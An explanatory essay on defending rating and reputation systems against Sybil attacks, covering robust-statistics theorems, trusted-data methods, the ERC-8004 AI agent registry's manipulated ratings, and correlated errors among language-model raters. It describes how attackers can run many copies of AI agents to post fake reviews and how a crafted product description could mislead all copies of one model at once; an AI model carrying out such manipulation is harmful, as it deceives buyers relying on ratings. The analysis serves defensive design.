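This guarantee weakens gradually, whereas the median fails abruptly once half the ratings are fake. But the guarantee doesn't limit k, so an attacker who can create identities for free can make the list arbitrarily long and inaccurate.

An operator could simply list the scores of randomly chosen raters. A sample of about 4.6/α raters includes at least one honest rater 99% of the time, so this list, like the theorem's, has a length of order 1/α. An honest rater's scores typically lie about σ√d from the honest average, which is 10σ for 100 items. The theorem gives a better guarantee only while log(2/α)/α is less than d. For 100 items, this means α above about 0.04, or fewer than about 2,400 fakes, which cost $24.

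The variance condition is also stricter than it looks. Suppose some honest raters are harsher than others, which shifts all 100 of a rater's scores by the same amount, with a standard deviation of half a star across raters. In the direction that weights all items equally, these shifts add up, and σ is at least 0.5 · √100 = 5. Every error in the table, measured in stars, is then at least five times what it would be if σ were 1.

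### Why a single score gains nothing

For one item on a scale of 1 to 5, returning a list is trivial because an operator can list all five grades without collecting any ratings. Once there are four fakes for every honest rating, 1/α is 5, and the theorem allows a list as long as the scale. Shorter lists are hardly more informative, since every possible score is within one star of 2 or 4.

The method is useful only when raters score many items. With five possible grades per item, ten items have 5¹⁰ possible sets of grades, or nearly 10 million, so a list of ten candidates rules out almost all of them. Honest raters can then be recognized by their pattern of grades across items. A fake crowd that copies this pattern does little harm overall, and one that departs from it forms a separate cluster.

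An attack that does little harm overall may still do a lot of harm to one item. Suppose 900 fake raters copy the honest pattern on 99 items and give five stars to the attacker's own product, which honest raters give an average of 2. The centre of the fake ratings is only 3 stars from the honest centre, and the whole difference is on that product. With σ = 1, the theorem allows a distance of about 5.5, so the algorithm may return the fake raters' answer and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee limits the total distortion across all items, but most sellers only want to distort one score.

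### Longer lists with smaller errors

A longer list can include a more accurate answer. For honest ratings that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction, earlier algorithms reduced the error to order √log(1/α), which is about 1.5 at α = 0.1 and 2.1 at α = 0.01. Chen and colleagues explain that this is the best possible if the length of the list may grow only as a fixed power of 1/α. They then ask how long the list has to be to contain an answer within any chosen distance δ of the truth. The length they find is

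exp(C · log²(1/α)/δ²)

for some constant C, and they prove that no method can do with a list of smaller order in the exponent. The number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so the list for 10,000 items need not be longer than the list for ten.

The number of fakes matters much more than before. With C set to 1 for illustration, a list that reaches δ = 1 has about 200 entries at α = 0.1 and 1.6 billion at α = 0.01. Halving δ to 0.5 at α = 0.1 also takes 1.6 billion entries. With 100 honest raters, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 costs the attacker an extra $90.

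To prove that such a list exists, Chen and colleagues look at how much of each candidate's bell curve lies closer to that candidate than to any other. If there were too many candidates, these parts would together require more data than there is. They also give an algorithm that runs in reasonable time when α and δ are fixed constants and only the number of items grows. But the constants can be enormous, because the data it requires includes a term exponential in the length of the list. For a list of 200, that term has 87 digits. The result settles what is possible in principle, but it doesn't give operators a usable method.

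### How trusted ratings choose from the list

An operator who needs a single answer can use a few ratings from trusted people. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. It has the same mixture of honest and arbitrary data, plus a small number of data points known to come from the honest population. In a rating system, these could be scores from employees, hired testers, or the user who wants the recommendation.

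They expect that on the order of log m trusted points are enough to choose from a list of m answers. To see why, suppose each trusted rating halves the chance that a particular wrong answer still looks at least as good as the right one. After t trusted ratings, the chance that any wrong answer still does is at most (m − 1)/2ᵗ. Keeping this below 1% takes 10 trusted ratings for a list of 10, 14 for a list of 100, and 17 for a list of 1,000. So if an attacker raises its spending from $9 to $999, the operator needs only seven more trusted ratings. However, the operator is still left with the error of the best answer on the list, and that error grows with the number of fakes.

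The two models are closely related because a method that works with j trusted points can be used without trusted points to produce a list of answers. The operator picks j raters at random, treats them as trusted, runs the method, and repeats this many times. With α = 0.1 and j = 3, about one group in a thousand contains only honest raters, so a list on the order of 1,000 answers probably includes one from an honest group. In general, the list has on the order of (1/α)ʲ entries.

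Trusted ratings can distinguish between answers only if the answers differ on the items those ratings cover. In the example where the fakes copy 99 honest scores and inflate one, a tester who checks ten random items has a 10% chance of checking the inflated one. The operator could check the products whose sellers have the most to gain, but then the protection comes mainly from the tester.

When there are few items, trusted ratings alone can be more accurate than the list. If t trusted raters score all d items, the average of their scores has an error of about σ√(d/t). For ten trusted raters and 100 items, this is 3.2σ, compared with 5.5σ for the list with 900 fakes. The untrusted ratings help more when there are many items. For 10,000 items, ten trusted raters alone have an error of 32σ, while the list's error stays at 5.5σ. But the theorem then requires 10,000 honest raters who have each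 scored every item, which few systems have.

### A theorem about workers and a manager

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a more realistic setting, in which each rater scores only some of the items. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and a manager wants to find the best fraction β of a large collection, such as essays that students grade for each other. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, but nobody knows which ones. Reliable raters agree with the manager on average, and their errors are independent. The others may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

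The manager assigns items to workers at random and also rates a few items personally. Let γ be the tolerated loss in quality (Steinhardt and colleagues call it ε). If there are as many items as workers, the theorem promises with 99% probability a selection whose average quality is at most γ below that of the true best items. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this takes

1/(βα³γ⁴)

ratings from each worker and

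1/(βγ²)

from the manager. Neither number depends on the size of the collection, so a manager with a million items has no more to rate than one with 100,000. Even if 90% of the workers are malicious, the theorem applies.

When α is below 1/2, the manager needs their own ratings of some items. Nothing else would distinguish reliable workers from malicious ones who copy their behaviour with the item names shuffled, such as by praising item 17 wherever the reliable workers praise item 4.

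The method exploits the fact that reliable workers roughly agree on which items are best. If it could sort workers into groups that agree, the reliable ones would form one large group, and at most 1/α groups can be that large. But in a big collection, two workers will almost never have rated the same item, so comparing them directly is impossible. Steinhardt and colleagues get around this in five steps:

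1. Arrange the ratings in a table with one row per worker and one column per item. Almost all of the table is empty.
2. Fill in a second table with each worker's estimated favourites. Every entry is between 0 and 1, and each row may add up to at most a share β of the items. Choose the entries to match the submitted ratings as well as possible, subject to a limit on how many different patterns the rows can contain.
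3. After all the workers have finished, have the manager rate a random sample of items.
4. Score each row by the manager's ratings of the items it favours. Keep the best rows, as many as there are reliable workers, and average them.
5. Turn the average into a definite set of items by a random draw, and repeat the draw if the result looks bad against a second sample of the manager's ratings.

The algorithm relies mainly on the limit in step 2 to filter out random errors. The rows of reliable workers should be nearly identical, so a few patterns are enough to describe them, while random errors would require many. The algorithm limits the nuclear norm, a substitute for the number of patterns that is much easier to compute with. The limit has to be loose enough for the malicious workers to have patterns of their own, because they can produce about 1/α shuffled copies of the reliable pattern.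 Most of the proof shows that they can't use this freedom to distort the reliable workers' rows very much.

The cap on each row prevents a different attack. Suppose only 10% of the items are good, and honest workers rate only those highly. Without the cap, a spammer who gives top marks to a random half of the items and the lowest marks to the rest would have far more influence than an honest worker. The cap lets every worker favour the same number of items.

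Sybil rows can survive step 4 only if the manager's ratings support the items those rows favour. This is why the timing in step 3 matters. If the attacker knew in advance which items the manager would check, its accounts could rate those items honestly and lie about the rest.

### What the theorem costs honest raters

If α falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while the ratio of items to workers stays the same, each reliable worker has to provide 1,000 times as many ratings. The manager's share rises by only about a third when β and γ are both 0.1, because it depends on α only through a logarithm. A Sybil attack therefore adds work mainly for the honest raters, who are also the people most likely to leave.

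In an actual attack, the number of items usually stays the same while the number of accounts grows. The work per rater is proportional to the number of items per rater, so ten times as many accounts reduce it by a factor of ten, and honest raters have to do 100 times as much work instead of 1,000. This holds only while items outnumber accounts, including fake ones. Steinhardt and colleagues leave open how much work is needed when raters far outnumber items, as they normally do for a popular product.

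Each worker must rate a very large number of items even without a severe attack. With α = 0.5 and β = γ = 0.1, the formula gives 800,000 ratings per worker, and with α = 0.1 it gives 100 million. A worker can't rate more items than exist, so at these settings the theorem applies only to collections at least that large. The manager's 1,000 ratings, or several thousand with the logarithm, are at least conceivable. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per worker can probably be reduced. Based on a loose analogy with related problems, they hope for order log(1/α)/(min(α, β)γ²), which would be about 2,300 at α = 0.1. The manager's number is already close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

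The theorem still holds when honest raters are harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they agree on the order of the items, but noise in their ratings weakens the guarantee. If items are either good or bad and a reliable worker judges each correctly with probability 3/5, the loss in quality can reach 6γ. To bring it back to γ, the manager has to set a target six times as strict, which multiplies the number of ratings each worker must give by 6⁴, or about 1,300.

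Ordinary review sites don't meet the requirement that the manager assign items at random, because customers review what they have bought. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole selection. If the manager wants the best 1,000 items and sets γ at 0.05, up to 50 worthless items can replace perfect ones. That is good enough for assembling a large dataset, but it does little to stop a seller who wants one product on the recommended list.

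### Comparing the ways to use trusted data

These results differ in what the trusted party must supply and what it gets in return. The amounts below again leave out constants.

| Result | Trusted data | Amount | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Honest raters' scores for all items | log(1/α) | Distance of σ√(log(2/α)/α) |
| Chen and colleagues | Honest raters' scores for all items | log²(1/α)/δ⁴ | Any chosen distance δ, for bell-curve ratings |
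| Steinhardt and colleagues | The manager's ratings of single items | log(1/(αβγ))/(βγ²) | Selection within γ of the best average quality |

Chen and colleagues obtain their result by choosing from their longer list. With δ = 1, they need about 5 trusted raters at α = 0.1 and 21 at α = 0.01, regardless of the number of items. With trusted raters alone, estimating 1,000 averages to the same accuracy would take about 1,000 raters. This large reduction depends on the impractical amounts of untrusted data that the longer list requires. Chen and colleagues describe finding the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data as a difficult open problem that others had already posed.

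In all three cases, the amount of trusted data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so creating many identities adds little to the trusted party's work. It instead increases the error, the amount of other data needed, or the work of honest raters.

### Influence earned by past accuracy

A buyer who follows a rating soon learns whether it was right. This experience also serves as a trusted rating, and a system can use it to choose which raters to rely on next time.

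Suppose 10,000 accounts advise a buyer on every purchase, and at least one of them is always right. The buyer follows the majority and, after each bad purchase, permanently ignores every account that recommended it. Because the buyer followed the majority, each bad purchase eliminates at least half of the remaining accounts. The buyer can therefore make at most 13 bad purchases, even if one attacker owns 9,999 of the accounts. With a million accounts, the limit is 19. The buyer doesn't need an honest majority because the result of each purchase shows whether the advice was right.

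This works only if the accounts exist from the start. Otherwise, the attacker can replace every account the buyer drops with a new one that has no record. So the system has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones.

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* draws on two existing ideas. Prediction markets reward or punish participants according to how much they improve or worsen a shared prediction, and online learning algorithms limit each participant's influence and adjust the limits over time. The paper's design, the influence limiter, withstands shills (raters paid or created to mislead) up to a number fixed in advance.

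A simplified scheme shows how this can work. Every account has a budget that limits how far it can change the prediction. The budget grows by the amount the account's changes improve the prediction and shrinks by the amount they harm it. An account that starts with a budget b can do at most b more harm than good over its lifetime. If each new account gets a budget of 1/1,000, a thousand shills can do a total net harm of at most 1. A shill can earn more influence only by improving predictions, and the extra harm it can then do is at most the good it has already done.

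This protection also limits honest raters, because they start with the same tiny budget. If each useful rating at most doubles the budget, an honest rater has to give about ten good ratings to get from 1/1,000 to 1, and until then the system ignores most of what that rater knows. With protection against a million shills, the rater needs about 20. Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommender robust against s shills must, in the worst case, discard about log s units of information from each genuine rater, according to a research summary by IGERT, an American graduate training programme.

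Even a logarithmic loss matters because many people rate only a few things. After five useful ratings, an honest rater has a budget of 0.032 in the scheme for a thousand shills and 0.00003 in the scheme for a million. The operator must also choose the number of shills in advance. If it prepares for a thousand and the attacker opens a million accounts, the net harm can reach 1,000 instead of 1. The influence limiter makes it easier to prepare for many identities, but it still needs a limit on k.

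DSybil, a recommender by Yu, Gibbons and others who also worked on SybilLimit, belongs to the same family. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) considers the guarantees of DSybil and the influence limiter similar to those of his own system, but with stronger limits on the damage per Sybil. These guarantees apply only if a decision-maker can get useful feedback on the same sources over many decisions. A buyer on a large marketplace rarely encounters the same reviewer twice, so the buyer has little experience of their own for judging whether to trust that reviewer.

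### Christiano's system

Christiano designed his system for communities in which the same people seldom meet twice. In each round, two of N users can interact, for example by trading or doing a favour. Each learns only their own gain or loss, which is at most ρ. One side can also be a film or a restaurant, for which it makes no difference who uses it, and the problem is then one of recommendation.

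The system keeps a table with the probability that each pair of users should interact. All probabilities start at 1. After each round, the users involved report how it went, and a learning algorithm raises the probabilities within groups that seem to do well together and lowers those between such a group and outsiders. The adjustments are small, and no probability falls to zero, so the system keeps learning about everyone.

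Take any group of users who follow the protocol, and compare what they earn with what they would have earned by dealing only with each other. Christiano proves that after T rounds they fall short by at most order

ρ · ∛(NT²).

The guarantee holds for every such group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system. Nobody has to identify the honest users, who can be a small minority.

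If t is the number of rounds per user, T/N, the bound amounts to ρt^(2/3) for each user in the system. If a bad transaction costs at most $20 and t is 1,000, each additional dishonest user can add on the order of $2,000 to the honest users' total loss. This is the most the theorem allows, and actual losses may be far smaller. Christiano also proves that no protocol can reduce the worst case below order ρt^(1/2) per user, or about $630 in this example. Honest users have to lose that much just to gather enough evidence about who is dishonest. New honest users raise the bound by the same amount as dishonest ones, although they usually lower the average loss by sharing the total.

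In his main example, a favour costs the giver 1 and brings the receiver an uncertain benefit. Suppose that the benefit is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so a favour creates a net gain of 1 on average. The receiver can't tell whether a favour failed by chance or never took place. Leaving out constants, the guaranteed gain for the average honest user is

αt − 4t^(2/3)/α,

which becomes positive only after (4/α²)³ rounds per user. That is 4,096 if half of the users are honest and 64 million if a tenth are. Christiano thinks the bound can probably be improved to order ρ√(NT), which would reduce these numbers to 256 and 160,000.

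The bound also counts every interaction, including those among dishonest users, so an attacker can weaken it by having its accounts record huge numbers of interactions with each other. Christiano hopes that future work will make the bound depend only on interactions that involve an honest user.

The theorem assumes verifiable identities, but digital signatures satisfy this assumption without limiting how many accounts one person can have. Christiano's system limits the damage from each dishonest user, but he writes that where Sybils are easy to create, the bounds "are not tight enough to discourage such an attack".

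He suggests that a deposit might help. Before each interaction with an established user, a new user would put down at least ρ, the most the other side could lose, and would get it back if the interaction went well. In the example with $20 transactions, an attacker would then need $20 for each Sybil it uses at the same time, instead of a cent. Honest newcomers would need the same amount. But in Christiano's model, only the user on the receiving end knows whether an interaction went well, so a dishonest established user could accept good service from a newcomer, report a loss and cost the newcomer the deposit.

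## Ratings among AI agents that can be copied cheaply

A human attacker who wants a thousand believable ratings has to write them or pay others to. Anyone who runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, can start a thousand copies instead. Each copy needs computing time and a cryptographic key, which is free. It can buy a service, use it, review it in its own words, and keep rating other services for months so that its account looks established.

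Copying AI agents weakens every defence that looks for differences between fake and honest raters. If the honest raters are also AI agents, the attacker may run the same software, and its copies can then behave exactly like the honest agents. A test that only humans can pass would exclude the honest agents as well. Copying doesn't give the attacker more money or more people, though, so limits based on either can still work.

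### An open registry for agents

ERC-8004 is an open standard for listing and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It went live on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file describing its services. The reputation registry records ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a rerun of the task by someone who has staked money on the result. It was not yet in use by mid-May.

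In an early draft published by Ethereum, an agent had to sign a permission before a client could rate it, and scores ran from 0 to 100. The draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. An agent could keep out hostile raters by refusing permission, but it could also give permission to its owner's other accounts. In the deployed version, any account except the agent's registered owner and operators can rate the agent without permission, and the rating can be any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. The designers expect other developers to build rating services that filter the raw records.

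In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain (BSC) | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
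| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

Most registered agents are placeholders. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of registered agents on Ethereum had no ratings by 9 June. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, and registered agents rarely rated each other. An ordinary account may also belong to a program, so this doesn't show how many raters were human.

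The ratings also have no common scale. Raters attach a free-form label to each value, and Xiong and colleagues found that under the label "review", some raters scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. On Base, 730 of the values above 100 were revenue figures. The mean and median of a perfect 5 and a perfect 100 are both 52.5, which is meaningless.

### Moving a score with one rating

The reputation registry returns the mean of whatever ratings the user selects. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, an attacker who wants the mean to be τ can submit a single rating of

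(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to 0, and the permitted range of ratings is wide enough for the same attack to work on any current or future agent.

Limiting ratings to a maximum of v prevents this, but an attacker can still add several maximal ratings. Raising the mean from m to τ takes

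n(τ − m)/(v − τ)

of them, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten ratings of 100 to reach 90. In practice most agents have far fewer ratings than that. Xiong and colleagues took 90 as the score at which a client might trust an agent, and looked only at labels that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent needed just one rating of 100 to cross the threshold, and 68–88% of agents needed five or fewer.

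A rating costs only the transaction fee, so the median cost of crossing the threshold was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. An attack on Base would therefore pay for itself if it brought in a third of a cent. Agents there with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. However, revenue is not the same as an attacker's profit, and the study did not measure whether higher scores bring in customers.

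### Ratings without a recorded purchase

A rating can include a reference to a payment or a completed task, but the registry doesn't require or check one. On Ethereum, 98.7% of ratings had no such reference, compared with 99.3% on Base and practically all on BSC.

Raters might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of the raters had ever sent anyone a digital-dollar payment of the kind x402 uses. They gave 5.1% of the ratings, so at most that share of ratings on Base can have come from customers who paid this way.

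A rating without a payment may still be genuine, because many ratings on Ethereum report whether an agent responds and how fast, which a monitoring service can test without buying anything. The evidence shows that almost nobody can check the ratings against a transaction, and that a system for anchoring ratings to transactions would have to start almost from nothing.

### Grouping raters by their first funder

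A new blockchain account can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it currency. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybils. They traced each rater to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They grouped raters that traced back to the same source, including raters on different blockchains, and flagged them as Sybils. They didn't count funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

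| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with only flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some groups of accounts also behaved as if one party controlled them. On Ethereum, nine accounts with the same funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of these ratings were 100. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder gave 21,863 ratings to 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

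The test can still flag unrelated people. Many people get their first currency by withdrawing it from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same wallet. Such a wallet is usually an ordinary account, and the study mentions no exclusion for exchanges. Platforms that set up accounts for their customers cause a similar problem. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also paid its customers' first fees, the test would treat all those customers as one principal.

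The test can also miss real Sybils. The 80 accounts on Base got their first funds from a contract, a funding source the test ignores. The researchers found the operator only by examining the transactions further. An attacker could also fund each account through a separate withdrawal from a different exchange.

A shared funder doesn't prove bad intent either. In the large BSC group, 73% of the ratings were exactly 70, an odd choice for someone trying to push agents to the top. Among BSC agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points. A company that tests agents automatically might leave such a pattern, but using 20 accounts would still make one evaluator's opinion look like 20 separate opinions.

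The flags would have to be wrong very often to change the overall finding. On Base, most ratings would be honest only if at least 46% of the flagged ratings were honest.

### What a median would change

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or trimmed mean, restricting ratings to a fixed range for each label, and limiting how much one account can contribute. They also want scores to depend on the number of separate raters who can show evidence of an interaction.

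The median would be an improvement for agents with many honest ratings. Ruining the most-rated agent's score would take about 1,552 fake ratings instead of one, which would cost about $4 at Base's fees. The average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings, and outnumbering those would cost just over one cent.

If the flags are mostly right, Sybils already outnumber honest raters. The contamination fraction is 0.926 on Base and 0.963 on BSC, or about 13 and 26 flagged ratings for every unflagged one. The median's guarantee holds only below 0.5. If a trimmed mean dropped the highest 20% and the lowest 20% of the ratings on Base, at least 88% of the remaining ratings would still come from flagged accounts.

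These are averages over a whole blockchain, and each agent has its own ε. For 86.8% of the rated agents on Base, ε is 1. Their scores come entirely from flagged ratings, so there are no honest ratings for a robust average to protect, and removing the flagged ratings leaves nothing to average. A registry could honestly display only that these agents have no score. On Ethereum, the overall share of 41.4% is below one half, but it combines agents for which ε is 1 with a much larger group, 73.6% of the total, that has no flagged ratings. A median can't fix the scores of the first group, and the second group doesn't need one until someone attacks it.

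### Requiring evidence, stake or a cap per principal

Xiong and colleagues also propose that every rating refer to a settled payment or a verified task. This would stop accounts from rating agents they have never used, but it wouldn't stop self-dealing. On Base, ratings that came with a payment reference were flagged just as often as the rest, 92.6% of the time. Most of those references seem genuine. Of the 669 ratings that cited an x402 payment, 668 referred to a real payment into the same escrow contract, a program that holds the money until a job is done. At least 600 flagged ratings therefore cited real payments. They could be self-dealing or come from honest customers who happen to share a funder.

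A registry would also have to match each payment to the agent it was for, which is often impossible at present. Several agents may share one wallet, and payments into the escrow contract don't identify the agent that will receive the money. Payment networks such as Anduin avoid some of these problems by counting only money that has reached sellers a buyer already uses.

Another proposal is to make influence expensive, either by weighting ratings by payment volume or by requiring a stake that the rater loses if someone successfully disputes the rating. Weighting by volume again encourages owners to trade with themselves. With stakes, the fewer honest ratings an agent has, the larger the stake must be. Suppose an agent has four honest ratings and a higher score would earn its owner $100. The owner needs about four fake ratings, so each must carry an expected loss of more than $25 to deter the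 fraud. If the chance of losing a dispute is 10%, the stake has to exceed $250. Honest raters would have to lock up the same sum to review a service that may cost a cent, and someone has to decide the disputes.

A cap on ratings per principal would deal most directly with copying, but its effect depends on whether it counts accounts or funders. The 20 accounts on BSC gave their 312 agents 21,863 ratings, an average of 70 per agent. Counting only one rating per account for each agent would leave about 2,780, or nine per agent, while counting one per funder for each agent would leave 312, or one per agent.

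Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping accounts by shared funding or by a verified identity, and barring an owner's whole funding group from rating its agents. Shared funding is easy to check, but it worked as a signal partly because nobody had a reason to hide it. Once funding determines how much influence raters have, an attacker will fund accounts separately, while honest customers whose accounts were funded through the same exchange will have to share one vote. A verified identity is harder to evade but relies on an issuer. The researchers have not built or tested any of these proposals, and they leave the problem of attackers who adapt to future work.

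*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) combines several of these measures in a ranking system for agent marketplaces. Agents that use a service report how many calls they made and how many succeeded, and the service may confirm the number of calls. The marketplace audits perhaps 1–5% of the relationships. Reports from verified, staked or technically attested agents count for more, and a new identifier starts with little influence and gains more over several reporting periods.

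Confirmation works when the two sides have different owners. If one owner controls both, they will confirm each other's reports, and an audit may find that all the calls really took place. Slow growth only delays an attacker, since a thousand copies can all wait at the same time. Krishanamachari and Rajesh report that their system resisted Sybil-style manipulation in simulations, but a real market would also contain attackers who know the rules.

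### Honest copies make the same mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people each use an AI agent to choose a translation service and submit an honest rating. All of the agents run on the same model, which overlooks mistakes in legal terms. The service makes many such mistakes, yet nearly every agent gives it five stars, so the median rating is wrong even though nobody has cheated and ε is 0.

A rating's error has a part that all copies of the model share and a part of its own, which depends on the task or on chance. Averaging more ratings cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part. If the errors have variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the mean of n ratings has an error variance of

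σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With independent errors, it would be σ²/n. The correlated ratings are therefore only as precise as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size, which survey statisticians attribute to Leslie Kish. At ρ = 0.5, a thousand ratings are worth 2.0 independent ratings, and so are a million, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. Even at ρ = 0.01, a thousand ratings are worth only 91.

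Shared errors also let an attacker raise ratings without opening accounts. A seller who finds a product description that misleads the model can raise the ratings given by all of the model's honest copies at once. Finding that description takes no more work when there are more raters, so a high outnumbering cost doesn't protect against this attack.

### How strongly models' errors correlate

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

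The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members had the same error rates but voted independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or estimating each model's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent panel.

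Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions on which people also disagreed. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth just 2.7 independent votes. People also share errors, but to a lesser extent. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

Other measurements give similar results. The effective numbers below come from applying the same formula to each study's mean correlation.

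| | Raters | Mean correlation | Effective number | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Checking product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Judging answers, human reference scores | 13 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Judging answers, GPT-4 reference scores | 13 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The product data come from *SynthAVE* (2026), whose 21 raters were different combinations of models and instructions. The panel beat every individual member, so combining correlated raters can still help. The two rows on judging answers are from *RoPoLL* (2026). The forecasts are from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared three models on 568 questions and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

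Using models from different developers makes raters only somewhat more independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. With these correlations, a thousand raters spread evenly over seven families would be equivalent to about 2.7 independent raters, compared with 1.9 if they all came from one family. Kohli found an even smaller difference, and the three most strongly correlated pairs in that study each combined models from different developers.

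*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

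Some pairs of models rarely give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares repeated answers by pairs of models to difficult science questions. Among comparisons in which at least one answer was wrong, the share with the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs. An operator might therefore benefit from choosing models that make different errors, not just models from different makers. Many of the measurements above involve models from 2024 and 2025, and all of the measurements come from tests with reference answers. None of them covers ratings by agents that had bought a service, where differences between customers' tasks would probably lower the correlation.

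### Who counts as the principal

A cap per principal needs a rule for which agents count as the same principal. An operator could group agents by owner, developer, model or deployment, and each choice solves a different problem.

An agent's owner gains from its false ratings and decides what it rates, so a cap against manipulation should apply to owners. Blockchain records don't reliably show who the owner is. For example, Xiong and colleagues found that one contract, belonging to the Olas project, held the identities of 605 services. Treating the holder of an identity as its owner would give those services one vote between them.

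A cap of one vote per AI developer would force all of a developer's customers to share a vote, including customers who compete with each other. The developer could bias all their ratings by changing its model, which is a reason not to rely on one developer's models alone. But even one vote per developer would not provide independent opinions, because different developers' models are correlated.

Grouping raters by model helps the operator judge how precise a score is. If 1,000 different owners run the same model and ρ is 0.5, the operator should count them as 1,000 raters when estimating the cost of outnumbering them, but as about two when calculating a margin of error. The operator shouldn't give extra weight to rare models unless it can verify which model produced a rating, because an attacker could otherwise label each of its copies as a different model.

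A deployment is one installation of an agent, with its own instructions, tools and data. It is the natural unit to rate, since two installations of the same model can differ greatly in quality. But a cap per deployment is useless, because every copy is a new deployment.

### Agents and owners on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives some idea of how many agents one owner may have. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* gives the same ratio but takes it from Wiz, so it isn't independent confirmation.

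The number of owners is uncertain. Neowin reports that the database held over 35,000 email addresses of human owners, not counting people who had only signed up for early access. If each address belonged to a different owner, there would be about 43 agents per owner. Some people may have used several addresses, which would make the ratio higher.

Neither ratio describes a typical owner. Wiz found no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a few people with a simple script could account for most of the total. Some of the "agents" may not have been AI, since Moltbook couldn't tell an AI agent from a human with a script, according to a Wiz researcher quoted in Fortune (2026).

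Suppose accounts like these could rate services, and each account submitted one rating. If honest owners had one account each and attackers averaged 88, attackers would control half of all ratings while making up just over 1% of owners.

### What an agent's identity certifies

An ERC-8004 entry shows that someone controls a key and has linked it to a description of an agent. According to its early draft, the Ethereum standard can't guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. The entry doesn't show who holds the key or how many other entries they have. The entry is also a transferable token, so its owner can sell an agent's identity together with its ratings, and the buyer may run different software under that identity.

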